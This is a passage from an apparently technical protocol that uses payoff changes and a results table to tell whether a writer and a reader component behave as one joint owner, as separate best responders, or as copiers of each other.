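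3. Where components have separate payoffs, change one payoff at a time. Hold the rule of the component that receives it fixed, and record whether the other components respond and in which direction.
4. Score the components and the group with the same measure. Look for groups that do badly although each member does as well as it can given the others.
5. Put the group in a state that only a joint change can improve. Leave all the rules free, repeat the run from several starting points, and compare the results with the predictions of joint planning and best response.
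6. Make the payoffs independent of what the components do, then force one component to behave differently. If the others follow, they are copying it.

The table shows the results that three of these steps would produce if a writer and a reader had separate accounts, each with the original payoffs, and both started at format 0.

| Test | One owner that values both accounts and compares all pairs of picks | Two best responders, each valuing its own account | Two components that copy each other |
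|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3: fix the writer at format 0 and pay its account 3 if the picks differ, nothing if they match | reader switches to format 1 | reader stays | reader stays |
| Step 5: restore the payoffs and leave both rules free | both switch to format 1 | both may stay | both stay |
| Step 6: make both payoffs constant and force the writer to use format 1 | reader has no reason to switch | reader has no reason to switch | reader switches |

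In step 3, the writer's account has to pay more than 1 for different picks. If it paid only 1, the two accounts would add up to 1 whatever the reader did, so even a single owner of both would have no reason to switch.

Some pairs will pass step 3 because they respond to both accounts, but fail step 5 because they stay at format 0 when both rules are free. Such a pair could be two agents that each value the total, or one owner that changes its rules in small steps. Starting the runs closer to format 1 would not distinguish these cases, because the pair would move to format 1 in both. If the engineer can't examine how the components were trained, the protocol can't determine the number of owners. The engineer can still predict that the pair will protect the total payoff against changes to one component at a time, and that the pair may miss improvements that need both components to change at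 once.
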